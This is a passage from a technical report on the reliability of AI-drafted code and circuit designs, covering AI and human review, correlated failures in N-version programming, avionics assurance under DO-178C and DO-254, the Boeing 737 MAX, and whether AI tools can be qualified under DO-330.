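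In many reviews, Opus appeared to rely on its memory of the official Django fix. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the rest. Perhaps Opus looked less closely at patches that resembled the fix it remembered, although the difficulty of the patches could also explain the difference. Each time a model skipped reasoning altogether, it accepted the patch.

False alarms seem to be especially common in security reviews. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs*, Santana, Gyaase and Zheng (2026) had Microsoft Copilot review 32 Verilog modules, five of which had no known weakness. Copilot reported at least one vulnerability in all five, often because the module lacked a lock or privilege check that it didn't need. The study counts 27 of the 32 modules as successes, but that count is based on testbenches Copilot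 wrote, which were the weakest part of its work. Some didn't reset the circuit between tests, so one test affected the next.

Experienced teams treat an AI finding as a lead to check. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe looking for planted flaws in the OpenTitan security chip. They used AI models to suggest flaws and reported a flaw only after confirming it with independent evidence, such as results from a simulation or a formal proof tool. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fixed more than a hundred problems that AI tools had found, but people still had to filter the findings.

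### Reviewing a circuit board

A board reviewer compares each connection with the datasheet for the part. This is slow because a board may have hundreds of parts and a single datasheet can run to more than a hundred pages. Ordinary electrical rule checks can confirm that a processor's reset pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the right reset circuit.

*DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that checks circuit schematics against component datasheets. The system divides the schematic into groups of related parts, such as a voltage regulator and its resistors. It finds the datasheet for each part and extracts the pin functions and electrical limits. An AI critic scores the extraction, and if the score is low, the system tries another source. Several copies of a review agent then check the same group pin by pin. Another agent merges their findings,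 giving more weight to those that recur and rechecking those that only one copy reported. The system posts the results as comments, with links to the datasheets. Reviewing a ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different parts takes less than 20 minutes.

DRCY runs on a platform sold by AllSpice, which employs Dumont and colleagues. They say that major hardware companies use DRCY, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates, so it isn't clear how much a board designer should trust a review that finds no errors.

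The copies can correct one another's random slips, but they all receive the same extracted datasheet. If the extraction swaps two pins, every copy will probably approve the wrong connection, which would be a common-cause error. The link to the datasheet helps only if a person opens it. Even then, the datasheet can't show hazards that come from how the board is used, such as an interlock relay that needs power to shut off the rack.

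### People reviewing AI-written work

There is more evidence about how people behave when they review AI-written code than about how many of its faults they find. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary software.

People look longer at code they believe an AI wrote. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer on a labelled passage when the code was complex, but the distance their eyes jumped between points suggested that they didn't scan it more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults but didn't measure whether participants found them, so the extra time may not have helped them catch any.

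The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as the requirement, which is risky if the prompt summarizes the real specification poorly. If an engineer's prompt for the interlock left out service mode, a reviewer who relied on the prompt wouldn't notice the omission.

Disclosing AI help made no detectable difference to code reviewers' ratings in an experiment that Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) report in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. In it, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The AI label perhaps made no difference because 97.8% of them used AI to write code themselves. But they rated the same code as better and more secure when the label said its author was a senior engineer. An AI draft might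 therefore get an easier review when a senior engineer submits it, although seniority didn't change the number of comments. The paper doesn't report how often reviewers found the planted bugs. Some left no comments at all on code that contained them, so the researchers made at least one comment compulsory partway through the experiment.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can affect people who read an AI review as well as those who read AI-written code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from an AI-written review found no more of the planted problems than developers who worked alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that the AI review redirected the experts' attention. They found more minor problems but no additional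 serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviewer was a 2024 model, and current ones would presumably find more of the serious problems. People may still look mainly at the places the AI flags, which is a reason to read the artifact before the AI's comments.

Other experiments, such as the one with students reviewing requirements, suggest that AI help can make people worse at checking for errors. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) sabotaged the AI's suggestions, and 17 of 21 participants missed both planted flaws.

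People are also poor judges of how well they work with AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people with AI assistants tended to write less secure code yet felt more confident about its security. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that 75% of them said they read every line of AI-written code. But the same developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, according to *Counting the Bandages* (2026). A reviewer's claim to have checked everything is therefore weak evidence.

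AI can also slow review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024 in which AI suggested patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the patches spent 5.5% longer on each change because they felt responsible for checking them too. Collapsing the patches by default removed the delay. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer reviewing each change. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain of review fatigue and find polished AI code harder to review. These are opinions, but they fit the idea that tired reviewers see fewer reasons to stop and check code that looks neat.

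Chains of AI tools could make automation bias worse. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that links a change to the wrong problem report. If the engineer approves the link without checking it, later agents will summarise the change incorrectly and may assign a reviewer with the wrong expertise. The paper argues that this risk exists but doesn't measure it.

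*Counting the Bandages* offers a rule for deciding when it makes sense to skip review. If a fraction *q* of drafts is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drafts are all clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that fewer than one draft in 1,000 is faulty would therefore need to audit about 3,000 drafts carefully and find no faults. The audited drafts also have to be for the same kind of task as the drafts that would skip review, and the audits can't reveal faults that the auditors are unable to see. Few safety-critical projects produce that many similar modules, so this rule will rarely justify skipping review.

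### Knight and Leveson's experiment

If two reviewers each miss one fault in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one fault in 10,000. Engineers once hoped to build reliable software on the same principle, using N-version programming. Several teams write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and didn't communicate. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same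 input significantly more often than Knight and Leveson calculated they would if their failures were independent. A later study by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

Theoretical work by Eckhardt and Lee explains why people who never talk to each other can make the same mistakes. A specification may be hard or ambiguous for certain inputs, and everyone is more likely to get those wrong. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs written independently fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often as the once in a million expected if their failures were statistically independent.

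Other researchers were more hopeful. Littlewood and Miller argued that deliberately using different development methods could make the versions more reliable as a group. Hatton later argued that several versions could be worth having even if their failures weren't independent. All three researchers allowed for shared failures and considered how much benefit was left.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

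Voting still helped on average. A single program failed 387 times per million inputs, while a group of three with majority voting failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues call this a useful engineering strategy, but the benefit was uneven. Voting removed every observed failure in 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three, or about two thirds. The other groups must have averaged about 416 failures per million inputs, slightly more than the average single program, so voting was nearly useless in them. Without a reliable reference program, an engineer couldn't easily tell which kind of group they had.

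Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of voting among AI-written programs across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the average share that passed every test from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When a single model wrote every program in the group, the figure was below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Even programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

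### Combining different models

Using models from different companies gives only some protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two of them, from different companies with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. If that is still true of newer models, replacing two mediocre reviewers with two excellent ones will reduce the number of misses but make the remaining ones more alike.

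Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found that 17 models together solved 150 of VerilogEval's 156 problems, though no single model solved more than 148. They suggest that a diverse set of models could nearly eliminate functional failures. But a problem counts as solved if any of the 17 models passes on any of ten attempts, so the benchmark's testbench has to identify a working draft among up to 170. An engineer with a trustworthy testbench could use models this way, but adding the other 16 models to the best one would solve only two more problems.

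Without such a test, the engineer has to choose among the drafts, and a majority vote can choose badly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the benchmark questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Law differs from circuit design, but the arithmetic of voting is the same, so weaker models that share a misconception can outvote the one that is right.

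Instead of having reviewers vote, an engineer can accept a module only when two different models approve it, and investigate whenever they disagree. In *RTLReviewBench*, Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules, and 217 of those verdicts were right. The engineer would have had to simulate only the other nine. Haiku alone accepted four faulty modules, while the pair accepted one.

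The only fault that Gemini missed was in the module with the immediate reset. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also overlooked the reset, although they rejected the module for a false reason. Models from three companies missed a fault that a simple test of the reset would have exposed.

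## How does avionics design assurance build confidence?

Aviation authorities require evidence that the makers of a new flight-control program looked for errors systematically and corrected them, and they require more evidence where a failure would do more harm. They rely on this evidence because they can't measure whether the program will fail less than once in a billion hours. It gives good reason to believe that the software meets its requirements, but much weaker reason to believe that the requirements are right. Faulty assumptions behind software requirements contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people.

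### From hazard to assurance level

Three industry documents guide most avionics design assurance. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware, including custom chips. In *AC 20-115D*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as a way to meet its rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. A manufacturer can propose another method but has to persuade the authority that it is adequate.

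Design assurance starts with hazards. The *DO-178C Technical Briefing* from LDRA, which sells verification tools, describes how engineers following ARP4754B analyse the aircraft's functions before they develop the systems. For example, a function that automatically tilts the tailplane to adjust the angle of the nose might stop working, or it might push the nose down when it shouldn't. Engineers judge how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. An unwanted push might count as major if pilots could correct it with some effort, but it would be catastrophic if they couldn't. The worst effect sets the function's design assurance level (DAL), and the engineers then assign levels to the hardware and software that carry out the function.

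The severity grades and probability limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the last two columns give the number of objectives in DO-178C.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Probability limit per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
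| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | 0 |

The limits are approximate. For a catastrophic failure, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit. It doesn't require a calculation for a minor failure.

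The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident rates in the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flight hours. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, about a tenth of these could be related to aircraft systems, or four in 10 million hours, and the new goal was less than one in 10 million. The last step, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition gets a hundredth of the total. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet every individual limit and still miss the overall goal.

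A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. The FAA counts several faults as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. So if two sensors share a power supply and it stops, the loss of both could count as a single fault.

Designers can sometimes use redundancy to lower the assurance level of individual parts. If a catastrophe would require two independent parts to go wrong, ARP4754B allows both to be level B, or one to be level A and the other as low as level C. This depends heavily on the parts being independent, and using two development teams is not enough to justify that claim, since separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

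Engineers can measure the rate at which a relay wears out, but a programming error is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. The probability limits therefore don't apply to software in the same way, and DO-178C assigns no failure rates to its levels. Engineers calculate the probability of hardware failures and rely on design assurance to deal with errors.

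DO-254 applies the same idea to circuits. Engineers can test a simple device completely, but a complex one needs planned requirements, reviews and verification. At levels A and B, the developer must add evidence, for example by analysing whether the tests exercised each element of the design or by proving properties formally. The interlock's rule has only eight combinations of inputs, but its timer has half a million states, and the firmware can receive far more messages than anyone could test.

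### What the objectives require

DO-178C sets objectives and leaves most of the methods to the developer. One objective is that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent. The developer proposes a way to show this, and the certification authority decides whether to accept it.

*Explicate '78*, a NASA report for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C level by level. Its breakdown shows that the biggest increase in work comes between levels D and C, which differ by 36 objectives, many of them concerning the detailed design and source code. Level B adds only seven more objectives, but it requires independence for 13 more than level C does. At level C, quality assurance does all the independent checks, examining whether the team followed its plans and standards. At level B, someone other than the author must also check, for example, whether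 the source code meets its detailed requirements.

For traceability, engineers link each requirement to the more detailed requirements below it, and link those to code and tests. For the interlock, an engineer could trace the 500 ms limit to the timer code and the tests that check it. Tracing back from the code, the engineer might find a leftover debugging command that resets the timer and has no corresponding requirement.

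*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes traceability as a proxy for safety and reliability. The proxy is useful but limited, because code can be fully traced to a requirement that was misread. In the interlock's drafted rule, for example, "not S" traces to the words "unless service mode is on", and it would do so even if the rule misread them.

Some requirements arise during design. Suppose an engineer decides that the interlock's timer will stay at zero while `valid` is high. Because the original requirement doesn't call for this, DO-178C classes it as a derived requirement, and the developer must send it to the people assessing the system's safety. One of them might ask what happens if `valid` sticks high, and so find the stuck-timer fault before anyone writes the code.

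In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) show how design assurance can uncover mistakes. They developed collision-avoidance software for drones, aiming for DO-178C level B. When they modelled the high-level requirements formally, they found a case in which the system detected a threat but didn't start an avoidance manoeuvre. One requirement didn't specify when to start manoeuvring, and another didn't specify which threat to deal with first. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements.

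A reviewer who hadn't drafted the requirements then checked all 16 requirements against a list of DO-178C objectives and found further problems, including one that nobody could verify. The reviewer named on the checklist is one of the report's two lead authors. DO-178C allows this because independence only requires a different person, who may be a close colleague with the same assumptions. The project was a case study, and the team didn't complete the integration phase, so it shows how the checks work but not how safe the finished software would be.

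Testers also write their tests from the requirements instead of the code. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists two kinds of test. Normal-range tests use expected inputs, such as a genuine permission message that should reset the interlock's timer. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as malformed messages, and a good set should catch the interlock firmware's mishandled −1. The testers then check which parts of the code ran during the tests. If some code never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose.

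This evidence is useful only if it describes the software installed on the aircraft. Under configuration control, engineers label every version, record every problem and change, and keep what they need to rebuild an old version exactly. They also control which files are loaded onto each aircraft. In 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed on a test flight, killing four people. Reuters reported that investigators were examining whether someone had accidentally wiped engine calibration data while installing software. Reviewing the source code would not reveal such a mistake.

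The authority audits the work too. The FAA has traditionally divided its software reviews into four stages, covering the plans, development, verification and final records. Auditors typically pick some requirements and follow them through the design, code and test results, because rechecking everything would take too long. The FAA can also delegate findings to people it has authorised, including a manufacturer's own employees. According to *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007), the authority approves software only as part of a particular aircraft or engine.

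### Four tests for the interlock

The code's level determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise it. At level C, they must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

The interlock's drafted rule cuts power when service mode is off and either permission has lapsed or power is over the limit. Two tests are enough to produce both outcomes, cutting power and leaving it on. With service mode off and power within the limit, the tester checks the rack once with permission and once without. But a program that ignored the power limit would also pass both tests.

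MC/DC needs at least four tests, one more than the number of conditions. The last two columns compare the drafted rule with the one the engineers meant.

| Test | A: permission lapsed | B: excess power | C: service mode off | Cut under (A or B) and C | Cut under A or (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
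| 4 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 3 and 4 for C. The drafted rule therefore has full MC/DC coverage.

Service mode should never disable the permission cutoff, but the four tests can't reveal this. Their results are the same whether or not service mode disables the cutoff, because none of them covers a lapse of permission in service mode.

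The only other way to reach full coverage with four tests is to replace test 4 with one where permission has lapsed, power is normal and service mode is on. The program would then leave the rack running in the dangerous case, but a tester who had misread the requirement in the same way would still record a pass. Testing all eight combinations wouldn't help this tester either. Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the code, but the expected results still have to come from a correct understanding of the requirement.

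### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Testers could try to measure reliability directly by running the software for a long time and counting failures. If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the test must be so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

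e^(−T/1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 billion hours

One computer would need about 342,000 years to complete the required 3 billion hours of testing. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years, far longer than the aircraft would stay in service. If the software failed once during the test, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, even if the failure was due to chance. If the engineers changed the program to fix the fault, they would strictly have to start the test again.

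Testing is much more practical for less strict targets. Showing that major failures occur no more than once per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, which 100 computers could complete in about four months.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that engineers couldn't feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a program has run for T hours without failing and testers have no other evidence, the chance that it will run for another T hours without failing is only about even.

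The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if its generator control units ran continuously for 248 days, because a counter inside them would overflow. Testers who restarted the units every day would never see this fault, even after three billion hours of testing. It is the same kind of fault as the interlock's sequence number running out.

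The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, so it allows manufacturers to use design assurance to reduce errors instead. At the most demanding levels, no direct measurement can replace design assurance.

### The safety record

As far as is publicly known, no fatal airliner crash has resulted from certified software failing to meet its requirements. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so they have probably flown more than a billion since DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, appeared in 1992. No laboratory could run a test that long. By the same arithmetic as before, a billion hours without such a crash would put the average rate below about three per billion flight hours, with 95% confidence.

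That average covers many aircraft types and software versions, so it can't establish the failure rate of any new program. It also leaves out crashes caused by software that met faulty requirements.

Two serious incidents each involved a hardware fault in a combination that the designers hadn't handled properly. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth. Australian investigators found that its software had used data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. One of its units was sending false spikes in the angle-of-attack data, and the flight-control algorithm couldn't filter out spikes that arrived in a particular pattern. Both crews landed safely. Benchmarks for AI-written firmware have the least coverage of such fault combinations.

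It is hard to know how much DO-178C contributes to airliners' safety record. Airliners also have backup systems and trained pilots, and airlines report incidents so that manufacturers can fix faults before they cause a crash. No comparable fleet flies with uncertified software, so researchers can't separate these effects. The record also comes almost entirely from software that people wrote, or that conventional tools generated from their designs, so it doesn't establish how well the same checks would catch errors in AI drafts.

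### Does process evidence measure reliability?

Critics object that a developer can satisfy every objective without knowing how often the software will fail. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) explains that proving the standard effective would require showing that meeting the certification objectives implies the software is correct. Nobody has shown this, and the people who wrote the standard never claimed it.

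Even the reasons for individual objectives are often unclear. Holloway and Graydon found many places where neither DO-178C nor its supporting material explains why a set of objectives should be enough. The committee that wrote the standard generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but often disagreed about why, and even more about which levels they should apply to. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) reports that the revision aimed to improve the guidance "without raising the bar", because DO-178B already balanced effort and confidence well. The good safety record makes that a reasonable conclusion, but nobody derived the balance from measured failure rates.

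Results can also vary a lot between projects that follow the same standard. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares two similar aerospace projects. One worked in short cycles and the other completed each stage in turn, and DO-178C permits both approaches. The project with short cycles had less than half as many defects relative to its size. A comparison of two projects can't establish the cause, but it suggests that the assurance level alone is a poor guide to the number of defects.

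One reply is that calling all of this "process evidence" is misleading, because many of the objectives concern the product itself, such as whether the finished program meets its requirements when it runs on the target computer. A failed robustness test is direct evidence about the software, unlike a signed checklist, which proves little by itself. Other objectives, such as those for planning and configuration control, mainly give people reason to trust the test and review results.

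Littlewood, the computer scientist John Rushby and others have offered a more mathematical reply. Design assurance might justify a probability that the software contains no dangerous fault. If that probability is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never causing a catastrophe during the life of the fleet, however often it would fail if it did have such a fault. Years of safe flight raise the confidence further, because a seriously faulty program would probably have failed by then. This reasoning fits the FAA's definition of an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type.

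By this argument, engineers could be justifiably confident without three billion hours of testing, but nobody has a reliable way to turn 71 completed objectives into a figure of 99%. The safety record makes a high figure plausible for experienced teams doing familiar work, but new teams and new ways of drafting have no such record.

Both replies also take the requirements as given. Under DO-178C, software counts as safe if it correctly implements its requirements, and the wider safety process is responsible for making those requirements safe. In January 2018, nine months before the first 737 MAX crash, Holloway and Graydon warned that a developer following DO-178C might correctly implement bad requirements, even ones that called for a hazardous state.

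### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

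The MCAS software behaved as Boeing had designed it to in two fatal crashes. On 29 October 2018, the active sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again responded to false sensor data on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The mistake began in the hazard assessment. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure, so using one sensor was acceptable. The lower classification also meant that Boeing didn't have to do the more rigorous analysis that might have led it to reconsider using one sensor.

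Boeing tested the assumption about pilots in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, the false readings also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of this.

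Boeing also changed the design during development, extending MCAS to lower speeds and letting it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. The audits failed too, because the FAA's engineers couldn't properly question a hazard assessment without knowing how much MCAS could do.

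There is a good deal of evidence that Boeing and the FAA applied the method badly, but the method itself also allowed the mistake. Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines and that relying on one sensor had met the certification requirements. Better tests of the code would not have caught the mistake, because the expected results were based on the same assumptions.

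Before the aircraft could return to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high-angle event. It also limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so pilots could always overcome it with the control column. Congress also changed the certification rules. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, which reflects those changes, a manufacturer whose safety case depends on a pilot's response should verify that the aircraft gives the right warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests.

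In its guidance, the FAA still doesn't ask for the probability that a pilot will make a mistake, because it considers such estimates infeasible. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, analysts can treat the correct response as certain. The interlock's engineers could similarly assume that a technician in service mode will notice when permission lapses and switch off the rack by hand. They might then give the missing cutoff a lower hazard grade, and everything that depends on that grade would receive less checking.

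## Can an AI drafting tool be qualified, or must its output be checked?

For now, someone has to check the output. Aviation's rules let engineers draft code with any tool, as long as they verify the result as thoroughly as they would a colleague's work. A tool needs qualification only when a team uses it to skip, shorten or automate a required activity and nobody fully verifies what it produces. Most avionics teams don't qualify their compilers, for example, because they test the compiled program anyway. DO-254 has a similar rule for circuits: a design tool needs no further assessment if someone independently assesses its output.

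A team that wants AI to save time on checking as well as writing would have to qualify the model, but the existing qualification method is poorly suited to language models.

### The DO-330 criteria and levels

DO-330 is the industry document on tool qualification. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that the committee behind it wanted to encourage automation, as long as a tool was at least as dependable as the manual work it replaced. DO-178C classifies tools under three criteria, based on what an error in the tool could do. The criterion and the software's assurance level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

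| Criterion | What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, when the team has also dropped other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 2 exists because DO-178C relies on overlapping checks. Suppose a static analyser reports that the interlock's firmware can never overflow a buffer. If the analyser replaces only the manual review for overflows, criterion 3 applies. If the team also uses the report to justify dropping the tests that send oversized messages, the analyser has replaced a second check, and criterion 2 applies.

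The effort required varies widely between levels. Pothon says that qualifying a code generator, the main example of a criterion 1 tool, takes about as much effort as for the airborne software itself. At TQL-4, the tool's requirements must cover everything it can do, and someone must verify that the tool meets them. At TQL-5, the team can qualify the tool without any vendor data, by stating what it needs from the tool and testing that the installed tool provides it. AI companies are unlikely to have avionics-style development records for their models, so only TQL-5 looks remotely achievable.

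An AI company also can't sell a model that is already qualified for every customer. Qualification applies to a stated use on a specific system, and the team has to declare that use in its certification plan.

### Four uses of an AI model

Suppose the interlock's firmware had to meet level A. If a model drafts it and engineers verify it fully, the model needs no qualification. The engineers review the code, test it against the requirements and measure coverage as they would for code a person wrote, so the team saves only drafting time. The team also has to record which files came from the model and who reviewed each one. Otherwise, an unreviewed draft could get mixed in with the reviewed files, and the team would be relying on an unqualified tool without knowing it.

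If the team skips even one required activity in that verification because it trusts the model, criterion 1 applies and the model needs TQL-1. For example, the team might keep the tests but cancel the code review, and the firmware that mishandles −1 would pass the obvious tests.

When a model writes the tests, a mistake in them can't add an error to the firmware, but it can leave an existing error undetected. The model needs no qualification if an engineer checks every test against the requirements. Otherwise criterion 3 applies, and the model must be qualified to TQL-5. Pothon gives the example of a conventional tool that turns test cases into detailed test procedures.

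TQL-5 looks too lenient if the model that writes the tests also drafted the firmware, because both may contain the same misreadings. DO-330 addresses such common-cause errors. According to Pothon, when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one, the team must ensure that a single error can't affect both. It can use tools that were developed by separate teams or that work in different ways, and it should look for shared components such as software libraries. Two language models trained on much of the same text arguably have a shared component too.

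A model that classifies tests as passed or failed from their logs also falls under criterion 3, or under criterion 2 if the team drops another check because of its results. If an engineer rereads every log, the model doesn't need to be qualified, but most of the time it saves is lost. Rereading only a sample doesn't remove the need for qualification, because it isn't full verification.

A team can also add an AI reviewer on top of all the required checks. Because the team claims no credit for the AI's review, the tool doesn't need to be qualified. This is safe only if people do the required checks as thoroughly as they would without the AI.

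### Where a language model fits badly

*AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) comes from Wind River, which sells operating systems for avionics. Charrier argues that a model's results are probabilistic approximations, which don't suit a qualification process built around predictable tools. He also asks how the developer trained the model, and whether anyone can estimate its false alarms and misses or explain its decisions. He concludes that a person has to stay involved until the standard changes.

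DO-330 requires the user to state what the tool must do. For a conventional code generator, more detailed requirements then list every rule for translating a design into code, so testers can check each one. Nobody can write such a list for a language model. The team could require that the model "writes C code that correctly implements the requirement", but they could test this only by verifying each program the model writes, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

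At levels above TQL-5, the requirements must also identify how the tool can fail and define how it responds, so that it doesn't produce wrong output. A compiler stops with an error message when a bracket is missing. A model given the interlock's ambiguous requirement may return a request for clarification, or it may produce a draft based on one reading without flagging the ambiguity. Prompting can make the request more likely but can't guarantee it.

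DO-330 requires an analysis of the tool's known problems at every level, including TQL-5. This works well when a compiler's vendor reports that one optimisation setting produces wrong code, because the team can switch the setting off. But engineers' knowledge of a model's limits is mostly statistical. For example, an engineer can't tell from Claude Opus 4.6's high failure rate on sequential logic which particular circuits to distrust.

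A team that changes a qualified tool also has to work out what to verify again. With a compiler, the list of modified components helps narrow the choice. When a company retrains a model, almost any behaviour may have changed, so the safe course is to repeat all the verification. The tool also includes the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieves and the programs it can run, and a small edit to any of these can change the code it writes. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the maker may change some of these without telling the customer.

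### What a frozen model can meet

Some of these problems are fairly simple to fix. A team can download an open-weight model, store the exact file, and record the instructions, settings and software it uses. It can also turn off the randomness in how the model chooses each piece of text. Rounding errors can still vary with the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests, which occasionally changes the output, but the team can keep those conditions constant too.

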